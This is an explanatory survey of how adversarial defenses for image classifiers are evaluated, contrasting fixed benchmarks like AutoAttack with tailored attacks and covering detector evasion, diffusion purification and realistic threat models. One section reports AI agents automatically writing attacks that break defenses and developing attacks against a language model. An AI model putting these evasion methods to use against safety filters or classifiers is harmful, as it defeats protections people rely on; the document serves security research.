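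An attack searches for the image with the highest loss, so it works only if a high loss means that the model misclassifies the image. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can return an image that the model still classifies correctly.

The usual cross-entropy loss can fail in this way. Suppose there are three classes, the first of which is correct, and the ball contains only two altered images.

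| | Probabilities | Model's answer | Cross-entropy | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Correct | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| Image B | 0.45, 0.54, 0.01 | Wrong | 0.80 | +0.18 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which is lower for image A. A perfect search therefore returns A, which the model still labels correctly, and the attacker wrongly concludes that there is no adversarial example. More steps or restarts would not help. The last column gives the older loss by Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. As Croce and Hein point out, the maximum of that loss is positive whenever an adversarial example exists, so a perfect search using it would return B.

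Detectors make the problem worse, because the attacker has to both fool the classifier and avoid rejection. One of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted class's lead over the others falls on average. It assumes that ordinary images keep most of their lead and adversarial examples do not. Roth and colleagues claimed that it detects 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The invented numbers below are for a detector that rejects any image whose lead falls by more than 2.

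| Image | Lead | Lead with noise | Fall | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepts |
| Found by PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 | Rejects |
| Found by a search for the smallest change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 | Rejects |
| Found by matching an ordinary photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 | Accepts |

PGD makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so the better it searches, the more suspicious the image becomes. A search for the smallest change stops at the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the answer. Roth and colleagues had also tried an adaptive attack, which averaged over the noise while running PGD. The averaging made the wrong answer more stable but left the model far too confident in it, and the attack's success rate stayed low.

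The attacker needs an image that the model misclassifies with ordinary confidence and resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues found a method that works against many detectors. They took an unaltered image from another class and searched the allowed changes to the original image for one that produced nearly the same values inside the network as the image from the other class.

### k-winners-take-all

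The k-winners-take-all defense is a good test case for the disagreement, because both fixed and adaptive attacks have succeeded against it. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed it in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019). They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken defenses that hide their gradients, so they tried to destroy the gradients instead.

A k-winners-take-all network replaces ReLU with a rule that keeps only the k largest values in each layer, typically the top 10% or 20%, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer keeps one value. One unit has the value 5.00 and another 4.99, and the next layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −3. The result is 5.00 × 2 = 10. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two values, the layer keeps the second unit instead, and the result jumps to 5.00 × (−3) = −15. A ReLU unit causes no such jump, because its output is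 already zero at the point where it switches off.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer these jumps lie so close together that almost any small change to the image crosses one. They knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could use in place of the function. They argued that even if one existed, the attacker would need it in every layer, and the errors would build up until the gradient was useless. Developers can still train the network, because a small change to its parameters causes jumps for only a few training images at a time.

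The experiments by Xiao and colleagues seemed to support their defense. A ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples kept 50.7% accuracy under their strongest attack when it used the defense, compared with 43.6% when it used ReLU units. They also looked for the usual sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that does better than the white-box ones. They made adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack, and tested them on the original. The original's accuracy was 67.2%, so this attack did worse than the white-box ones.

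Tramèr and colleagues objected that this check was too weak to find anything. Replayed examples usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy of about 50% or lower. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a separate study of recent defenses, also calls the original paper's black-box test weak and not adaptive. A black-box attacker who can query the model may do much better than one who replays old examples.

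The attackers began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of the original tests' 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved an image in a random direction and recorded the correct class's lead. Within a change of 0.1% of the input, the lead stayed roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again. The gradient at any point therefore described only a tiny plateau. Imagine a staircase that leads up but whose steps each tilt slightly downwards. The slope of any one step points the wrong way, but comparing heights several steps apart gives the right direction.

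Their final attack estimated the average slope over a neighbourhood about as wide as the ball, from 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps. It reduced the adversarially trained network to 0.16% and a version without adversarial training from 13.1% to 0%. Two networks appear in this dispute, and the results for one do not carry over exactly to the other:

| Network, with adversarial training | Evaluation | Accuracy left |
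|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Original paper | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack from 30 starting points | 7.40% |
| ResNet-18 | Original paper | 50.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Adaptive attack | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues give the original ResNet-18 figure as 50.0%. The original paper and AutoAttack limited the change to 0.031, and the adaptive attack limited it to 8/255, which is larger by less than a tenth of one colour step. That difference cannot plausibly explain a fall from 50% to nearly zero. But nobody can say how much of the gap between 7.40% and 0.16% comes from the attack and how much from the network.

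The defense also undid the benefit of adversarial training. The same network with ReLU units had kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests, though no one had attacked it as hard as the defended network. If a defense stops the training attack from finding strong adversarial examples, the model learns to resist only weak ones.

AutoAttack's score of 18.50% had already refuted the published claim and put k-winners-take-all far below ordinary adversarial training. That score was enough to choose correctly between defenses, but it would have misled a reader who wanted to know whether the idea gave any robustness, because it looks like a modest success. The score fell to 7.40% only after Croce and colleagues noticed that something was wrong.

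### The cost of a tailored attack

Supporters of fixed attacks accept results like these and list them on RobustBench, but they argue that tailored attacks cannot be the routine test. Croce and colleagues describe tailored attacks as time-consuming and hard to standardize, and Croce and Hein wanted a test whose result does not depend on who runs it. An expert may find a weakness that a less skilled researcher would miss, and a reader who learns only that an attack failed cannot tell how skilled the attacker was.

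The adaptive attack on k-winners-take-all also used more computation than AutoAttack does. It used two million random points per image, while AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Some of the adaptive attack's success may therefore come from the extra computation, although someone first had to work out how to use it.

Tailored attacks make it hard to compare defenses. The thirteen defenses each faced a different attack, so their final accuracies don't show which defense is best. If one keeps 5% accuracy and another keeps 20%, the attackers may have had a better idea for the first. The results still show that the defenses can be broken, but a leaderboard needs scores from tests of similar difficulty, which tailored attacks don't provide.

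Fixed attacks also did better on these defenses than the 2020 argument would suggest. Croce and Hein tested seven models from four of the thirteen defenses, and for every model they measured an accuracy 11.5 to 33.9 percentage points below the published one. They had to adjust the attacks for one of the four defenses, which makes random choices. Their study does not include the other nine defenses. At least two of those are detectors, and AutoAttack looks for a wrong label without checking whether a detector would reject the image.

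These results support using fixed attacks as a first test and tailored attacks as the stronger one. Tailored attacks do not break every defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice after years of adaptive attacks. It also notes that the method scales poorly to larger models, does not protect against other types of change and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

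### Whether a program can design the attack

Tramèr and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning for each defense. The objections about time and skill would be much weaker if a program could do the expert's work.

Evidence against the first half of that claim appeared within a year. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed that adaptive attacks reuse a limited number of building blocks. They wrote a program that searches through combinations of these blocks for each new defense, and tested it on 24 defenses. For 10 of the models it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did, and for the rest it was about as strong or slightly stronger. The attacks were still tuned to each defense, but by a program. People had supplied the building blocks,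 however, so the program could still fail against a defense that required a new one.

AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) could in principle go further by reading the paper and inventing an attack. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the four authors from 2020, later helped build a test of this ability, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). An agent receives the description and code of a defense for images and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. Scoring requires no judgement, because anyone can measure the defended model's accuracy on the resulting images.

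To collect defenses, the researchers started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 that described distinct defenses with public code. Most of the code still would not run after several hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, the researchers added 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as simple exercises for a course on evaluating robustness.

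| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on real defenses, March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4, July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined, July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The July figures come from the conference version by Carlini and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. The exercises include versions of published defenses with tidier code, so understanding messy research code seems to be much of the difficulty. Newer models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

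The successes counted in these percentages are not definitive breaks. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses, in which case the original defenders could fairly say that the agent had attacked something else. Published breaks of some defenses may also have been in the models' training data, but this seems to have helped little, since success rates did not rise significantly even when the researchers gave an agent the paper describing the attack. An agent may also sometimes succeed with a generic gradient-free search rather than an attack designed for the defense.

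Agents have since begun to improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help developed attacks that succeeded up to 80% of the time against one language model, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing methods.

The general claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore no longer holds, but the claim that no single fixed attack suits every defense still does. Automation could also bring the two sides closer together, because evaluators could give the same agent the same instructions and computing budget for every defense, making the effort equal even though the attacks differed. Defenders could then no longer complain that only their model had faced an expert. A low score would still refute a claim of robustness. How much a high score showed would depend on the agent's skill, and the agents of 2025 failed to break most of the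 real defenses.

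## The view that small-perturbation tests measure the wrong thing

Supporters of fixed attacks and supporters of tailored ones disagree about how to search the lp-ball, but both accept that it is the right place to search. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that most defense papers motivated by security studied attacks under constraints that no real attacker faces. If so, even settling whether a defense withstands perturbations of up to 8/255 does little to show whether it makes any system safer.

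"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) found the same rules in well over fifty recent papers. The attacker receives a random image from the data, may add a change with an lp norm of at most epsilon, and wins if the model misclassifies the altered image. The paper does not criticize older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, or researchers who use small changes to study how networks learn.

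### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Freedom | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor passing cameras and guards |
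| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain kind of content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone |

Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get past a program that compares the stream with the original. The viewers want the stream to stay up, so they put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already use such tricks. A person who posts intimate pictures of someone to harass them must also preserve the content, although the viewers are not accomplices in that case.

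The banned visitor belongs to a group whose faces are all in a database. Guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the faces, so any member of the group can try any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face. How much the disguise differs from the face underneath doesn't matter, because the guards never compare the two. Spammers and malware authors don't have to stay close to an original either, since they can write a new message or program from scratch. The phone thief can hold anything up to the camera, because nobody is watching.

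Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a product or service where an attacker must make a change that nobody can detect. A subtle change may help an attacker deny the attack or use it for longer. But an attacker whose subtle change fails can try an obvious one, or start from a different image.

The lp-ball is a poor model even of undetectable changes. If an image contains a sharp edge between black and white, shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full 255, yet few people would notice. A larger epsilon doesn't help, because one image can look almost identical to the original while another at the same distance looks badly damaged.

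### Easier attacks

Defense papers often gave the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones. Similarly, a licence plate that only a computer misreads is of little use to a driver who wants to avoid traffic fines, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate would stop both the computer and the person from reading it.

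Some attackers don't need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model makes a mistake. The CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of unaltered images, so this would take about eight tries on average. Many defenses make such mistakes more common, which makes this attack easier. In a similar way, Twitter users fooled a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, using a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a costume.

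The paper records that Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, disagreed with the others about how much ordinary test errors matter for security. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. For example, the one-step attack produces only one altered image from each original, a tiny fraction of all possible images, but it reliably fools most undefended models.

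The group also tried two attacks on the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel value. One attack changed only background pixels more than two steps away from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed easy to read, but accuracy fell to 0%. The other drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the model's parameters, and needed a median of six tries. Both attacks went far beyond the 0.3 limit, so they don't refute the robustness claim, but they show how little it covers. A limit large enough to allow the background changes would also allow images of other digits, so no meaningful limit could have covered that attack.

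### Who moves first

Threat models usually specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, but not who moves first. If attackers must commit to a method before the defender builds a model, their method produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished model and look for inputs it gets wrong, which is much harder to defend against. Many real contests have repeated rounds, as when spammers change their messages, the filter's operators retrain it on the new ones, and the spammers try again.

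Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules on this point might have avoided the cycle in which researchers proposed detectors of adversarial examples and Carlini and Wagner broke ten of them in 2017. Several detectors looked for statistical traces left by existing attacks. This can work against an attacker who has already chosen a method, but not against one who designs images to evade the detector. If the defenders had claimed only to catch the attacks then in use, a new attack would not have contradicted them. Clearer rules would not have been enough for all ten detectors, however, because six did much worse than their designers had believed even against an attacker who did not know about them.

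Gilmer and colleagues did not expect better rules to end the cycle while researchers kept measuring worst-case robustness in an lp-ball, because computing it exactly is NP-hard. For the short term, they suggested listing several families of changes that preserve an image's content, letting defenders train on some and testing on the others. Anyone can measure this score exactly, but it is an average over a chosen list, and they admitted that it would not be enough against an intelligent attacker.

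Later benchmarks show that a fixed test need not use an lp-ball. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) based one on the tricks people use to get forbidden images past a website's filters, such as overlaying a harmful image with a harmless image or pattern. They describe such tricks as a more common threat than lp-bounded attacks.

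### A contest with no distance limit

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. They pointed out that the balls around a set of test images contain a tiny share of all possible images. On CIFAR-10, the balls of radius 8/255 around all 10,000 test images cover less than one part in 10^3614. Most of the remaining images are meaningless noise, so this fraction exaggerates how much the tests miss, but they also include every new photograph an attacker might take.

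The task was to tell birds from bicycles. A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single confident mistake would defeat it. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers allowed them to abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and required correct answers on the rest.

Suppose the makers of the invented filter train their classifier on this task and enter it. They must publish readable code and the trained model, and the model must withstand every image submitted against earlier entries. An outsider studies the model, photographs a bicycle in odd lighting and uploads the picture, which the model labels as a bird. At the end of the week the organisers publish the picture and send it to at least three people. If all of them are certain that it shows a bicycle and no bird, the outsider has broken the defense.

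The makers have few ways to dispute a successful attack. They can't say that the change was too large, because there is no original picture to compare with. The rules allow the attacker to know everything about the model and to design images for it. The makers can't say that a different system was tested, because the organisers run the makers' own program. They also can't say that they never claimed to handle this type of attack, because every entrant claims that its model never confidently mislabels a clear picture of a bird or a bicycle.

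People can still dispute what a picture shows. Brown and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing a task on which people rarely disagree and excluding doubtful images. The bird or bicycle must be real and complete, with nothing in front of it, and fill at least half the picture. Judges may choose "definitely yes" only if they are confident that no other judge would answer "no", and one doubtful judge is enough to reject an image.

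Defenders who still disagree can appeal to a review board, which may ask more people or decide for itself. The board must publicly explain any decision to overrule the judges. It also chooses which defenses to "stake", which means offering a small reward for breaking them, though defenders may put up the money themselves. A staked defense that nobody breaks for 90 days wins half the total prize money. Before paying, the board must check every image the judges rejected, in case one was a valid attack.

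Requiring judges to agree unanimously is practical for birds and bicycles, but it would be harder for a filter that has to recognise harassment. The contest also can't rank the defenses that fail, because a defense fails whether it makes one mistake or a thousand. Surviving for 90 days shows only that nobody who tried succeeded, which is stronger evidence if the prize is large enough to attract skilled attackers. Brown and colleagues had not yet set the prize amount.

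### A warm-up without a main event

Brown and Olsson announced the contest in September 2018 in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. They planned to start with a warm-up against fixed attacks and to open the full contest once researchers could conclusively beat those attacks. Two of the warm-up attacks were limited by lp norms, and the third rotated and shifted the images.

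Brown and colleagues expected defenders to pass the warm-up without solving the real problem, and wrote a defense in a few lines of code to show this was possible. It added a little random noise to each image and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the boundary between the classes, which one lp attack follows, and the rounding removed the small differences in output that the other relies on. This stopped both lp attacks without making the model more robust.

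According to the contest's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the two lp attacks. A December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every warm-up test. These scores leave out the 20% of images on which a model may abstain. The page still says that the organisers are checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

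The main phase appears never to have run. Good First Issue's directory page *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* lists the project under the account of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and shows no code changes since September 2020. So the carefully designed rules have not been tested in a real dispute. The only part that took place was a set of fixed attacks, which the organisers had considered too easy to pass.

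### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues relied mostly on plausible cases. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker who computed gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues found that a small number of the others used evasion techniques known for decades. The project's website, also titled *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

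Neither search could rule out gradient attacks. Victims may never notice a subtle attack, and unnoticed incidents do not enter databases. The phishing sample contained only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently misclassified. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a slide that says "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

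A larger study of phishing also found that simple methods were popular. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing sites collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers had removed logos or login forms, changed a logo's colours, or written "facebook" in capitals in a different font. When Ji and colleagues made small adversarial changes to logos themselves, these also fooled detectors, often more than one. Detectors are therefore vulnerable to small perturbations, even though attackers seem to have had easier options.

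Network intrusion looks similar. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that the detector isn't built to answer their queries. But attackers can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who generates random variants of a file and keeps the one that works best.

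Real attackers also face more than a single model. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spam message at Facebook has to pass several layers of checks, some of which use no machine learning. The early layers block attackers who send many test messages, and the verdict is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell what worked.

Apruzzese and colleagues also object to measuring an attacker's effort only in queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal paying for people's time might well prefer the quicker team.

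In a few situations, someone would want a barely visible change. *AdVersarial* (2018) describes how a website could defeat an ad blocker that examines pages as images. It presents a faint pattern, 40 by 1,020 pixels, designed for the white background just below an advertisement on BBC.com. Publishers have a reason to be subtle because they don't want to spoil their pages. But they also control the whole page and can reuse one pattern everywhere, which gives them more freedom than the usual rules allow. People hiding from face recognition might also want the changes to their photographs to be invisible. *AuraMask* (2026) mentions that intuition but develops attractive filters for the purpose, which suggests some users would accept visible changes.

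### How common attacks must be

The rarity of such attacks matters because robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues give a simple way to compare the two costs. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A on normal inputs and fails on every attacked one. A robust model has the slightly lower accuracy A − z on all inputs, attacked or not. If attackers send a share p of the inputs, the error rates are

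ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA

robust model: 1 − A + z

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A on normal inputs and fails on every attack, while a robust model has accuracy A − z on both. If a fraction p of inputs are attacks, the robust model makes fewer mistakes only if pA is greater than z. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

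The robust models on CIFAR-10 were far from that. The best network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 labelled 89.69% of unaltered images correctly, and 59.53% under AutoAttack. It would make fewer mistakes than an undefended model that scores 95% and 0% on the same two tests only if attackers sent more than about 8% of all images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for the adversarial logit pairing defense, which was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

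These thresholds hold only if all mistakes are equally harmful. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the 8% threshold would fall to about 0.9%. So a bank that loses money to every successful fraud may want a robust model where a photo-sorting app would not.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The people who build and defend the benchmarks accept much of this criticism. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues still called working within lp-balls "a useful exercise", because a precise limit makes careful work possible and a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. When Croce and colleagues presented RobustBench, they likewise called resistance to small lp changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". The two sides also overlap. Goodfellow helped write the critique, the contest proposal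 and the guidelines, and Carlini helped write the last two.

The reply is that small perturbations are among the changes a real attacker can make. A pirate who can crop a video can also change each colour value by a few steps, so the pirate can exploit any error inside a small ball. If a model keeps 60% accuracy against attacks inside the ball, it can't keep more than 60% against an attacker who can make any change that preserves the content.

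This holds only if both attackers are equally good at finding errors. Benchmarks assume white-box access, which a pirate rarely has, so a model might fail the benchmark on images that no pirate would find. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues had rejected the weakest of these defenses, those that work only against an attacker who does not know that a defense exists. A company choosing a filter for this year's spam has reason to side with Apruzzese and colleagues, provided it can replace the filter when spammers adapt.

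The guidelines also give a reason unrelated to attackers for studying small changes. People barely notice a change of 8/255, so a model fooled by one must process images very differently from a person. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to that motive, and suggested presenting defenses against small changes as contributions to machine learning instead of security. They said Goodfellow and two co-authors originally meant lp-balls as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones.

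The model that is more accurate under small perturbations won't necessarily be more accurate against an attacker who can make those perturbations and other changes too. If two models have 60% and 50% accuracy under small perturbations, those figures are only upper limits on their accuracy against the less restricted attacker. If that attacker can also crop the images, the first model's accuracy might fall to 5% and the second's to 40%.

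## Whether the conventions settled later disputes

A benchmark could end arguments about the claims it covers even if it reveals little about real attackers. By 2020 most defenders of image classifiers stated a norm and an epsilon, and from that year they could also run AutoAttack and compare their scores with those on RobustBench. If these conventions worked, later breaks should have been harder to dismiss. In the best-documented disputes since then, some of the old replies to breaks seem to have disappeared, while arguments about code seem to have become more common.

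### Standard attacks run in the wrong place

Some defenses do extra work on each image at test time, such as running a small optimization to remove an attacker's changes or adjusting the classifier itself. RobustBench excludes these defenses, so the people who propose them have to arrange their own tests. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine and measured lower robust accuracy for all of them than earlier evaluations had. Five of the nine added the extra step to a classifier that was already robust. It helped none of them, and four did slightly worse than the classifier alone.

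A misunderstanding about AutoAttack had inflated some of the scores. SODEF, one of the nine, passes the output of a robust classifier's inner layers through a further layer that solves a differential equation, which is meant to cancel small disturbances. Its designers ran AutoAttack on SODEF directly, and also ran it on the original classifier and tested SODEF on the resulting images. They reported scores of 57.76% for SODEF and 53.69% for the classifier alone. But when AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original photograph by default. AutoAttack had failed against the classifier on more than half of the images, so more than half of the images reused on SODEF were unaltered photographs.

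Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead kept the most damaging version of each image, whether or not it had fooled the original classifier. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% against AutoAttack's default output and 52.2% against the more damaging images, so the default setting raised its score by almost nine points. The default setting also explains why AutoAttack looked weaker than a simpler attack when Mao and colleagues tested their own defense. Accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack and 63.83% under the simpler attack.

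In one case, a fixed attack was enough to expose a defense's weakness. Alfarra and colleagues had proposed nudging each image in whatever direction makes the classifier more confident in its current answer. This rarely changes the answer, so the defended model makes nearly all the same mistakes as before. They reported 79.2% accuracy under attack, but their tests left out adversarial examples made against the original classifier, which they noted would get round the defense. RayS, an attack that uses only the labels a model outputs, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense.

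Some defenders could still reasonably object that the attackers had tested a different setup. Chen and colleagues had reported 50% accuracy at an epsilon of 2/255 and had argued that attacking through their optimization was infeasible. Croce, Gowal and colleagues could reproduce only 34.5%, because the paper and code left out some settings. An attack with approximate gradients then reduced that to 5.6%. The defense by Mao and colleagues compares each image with others in the same batch. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested it with batches of 50 images instead of 512 and let the attacker alter the whole batch. To check whether this gave the attacker an unfair advantage, they built a version that hid the comparison images from the attacker, and it too was no better than the plain classifier.

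They thank the defenders for answering their questions, but do not record whether the defenders accepted the results.

### Diffusion purification and the number of tries

One of the nine defenses made an undefended classifier much more robust. Adaptive denoising purification adds random noise to an image and uses a generative model to clean it. Its reported accuracy under attack was 69.71%. In the re-test it was 33.7%, compared with 0% for the classifier alone. Classifying an image took 176 times as long with the defense as without it.

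The same idea became popular through DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. DiffPure adds enough noise to an image to drown out an attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model removes the noise in many steps. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

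To attack the whole system, a researcher needs a gradient through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results can take too much memory. DiffPure used the adjoint method, which avoids this storage by running a numerical solver backwards through the process, but the gradient is inaccurate if the solver is. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. They ran 200 steps of PGD on 512 images and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. Accuracy under this attack was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the gradients came from the adjoint method.

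The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy even when it used the shortened purifier, almost 17 points more than PGD did. On ADP, AutoAttack left 59.53% and PGD left 33.48%. The PGD figure is close to the 33.7% that Croce, Gowal and colleagues found. When two groups get nearly the same figure, it is harder for defenders to blame the result on a mistake in one group's code. Lee and Kim recommended PGD over AutoAttack for this type of defense.

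Agreement between groups did not end the argument over DiffPure. *ADBM* (2024), which introduces a rival purifier, reports 45.83% for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, about the same as Lee and Kim's figure. But in *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025, revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found problems in all earlier programs for computing exact gradients through such purifiers. For example, a widely used software library rounds the times at which it calls the diffusion model, so a gradient calculation that ignores the rounding calls the model at slightly different times than the original run did. Most earlier evaluators had also averaged over too few random draws, which left their gradients noisy.

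With corrected gradients and up to 128 draws, AutoAttack did much better than the earlier attacks. Its poor results in 2023 may therefore have been largely due to the gradients it received. This supports using fixed attacks, but only after someone has written and checked gradient code for the type of defense being tested.

Kassis and colleagues also dispute how to score a defense that makes random choices. Most evaluators had purified the attacker's final image once and checked the label. If an altered image fools the system in 10% of purifications, a single check will usually count it as correctly classified. But an attacker who can submit the same image ten times, as someone might on a login page, has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once. When Kassis and colleagues tested several purifications of each image and corrected the gradients, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

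This figure and Lee and Kim's 46.84% measure different things, so the lower one doesn't show that the higher one was a mistake. A threat model for a randomized defense has to specify how many tries the attacker gets, as well as a norm and an epsilon. Otherwise, defenders and attackers can each choose the number that suits them.

Kassis and colleagues suggest purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of getting the wrong label, the chance that six or more do is about 0.03%. An attacker can still look for an image that is misclassified after most purifications, but the vote kept some robustness against norm-bounded attacks. Kassis and colleagues then defeated it with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. If those changes exceed 8/255, they show a practical weakness but do not refute a claim about robustness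 within the lp-ball.

### A bug in the attack

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines the outputs of a network's inner layers on noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. That November, Jie Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an adaptive attack reduced the method's accuracy to nearly zero. The attack used perturbations as large as 160/255, although the limit was 8/255.

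The attackers had run PGD up to 20 times in a row, starting each run after the first from the previous run's output. Each run stayed within 8/255 of its own starting image, but the total change could be larger. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two runs, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Zhang agreed by email on 10 December, and Tramèr, the senior author of the attack paper, apologised publicly two days later, less than three weeks after that paper came out. Both sides had accepted the limit of 8/255, so they only had to check whether the attack had stayed within it.

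The attackers corrected their paper and thanked Fort for finding the bug. On 100 images from each data set, the corrected attack reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack had left it at 61.8%, and to 14% on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack had left it at 47.9%. The original result was wrong, but AutoAttack had still greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

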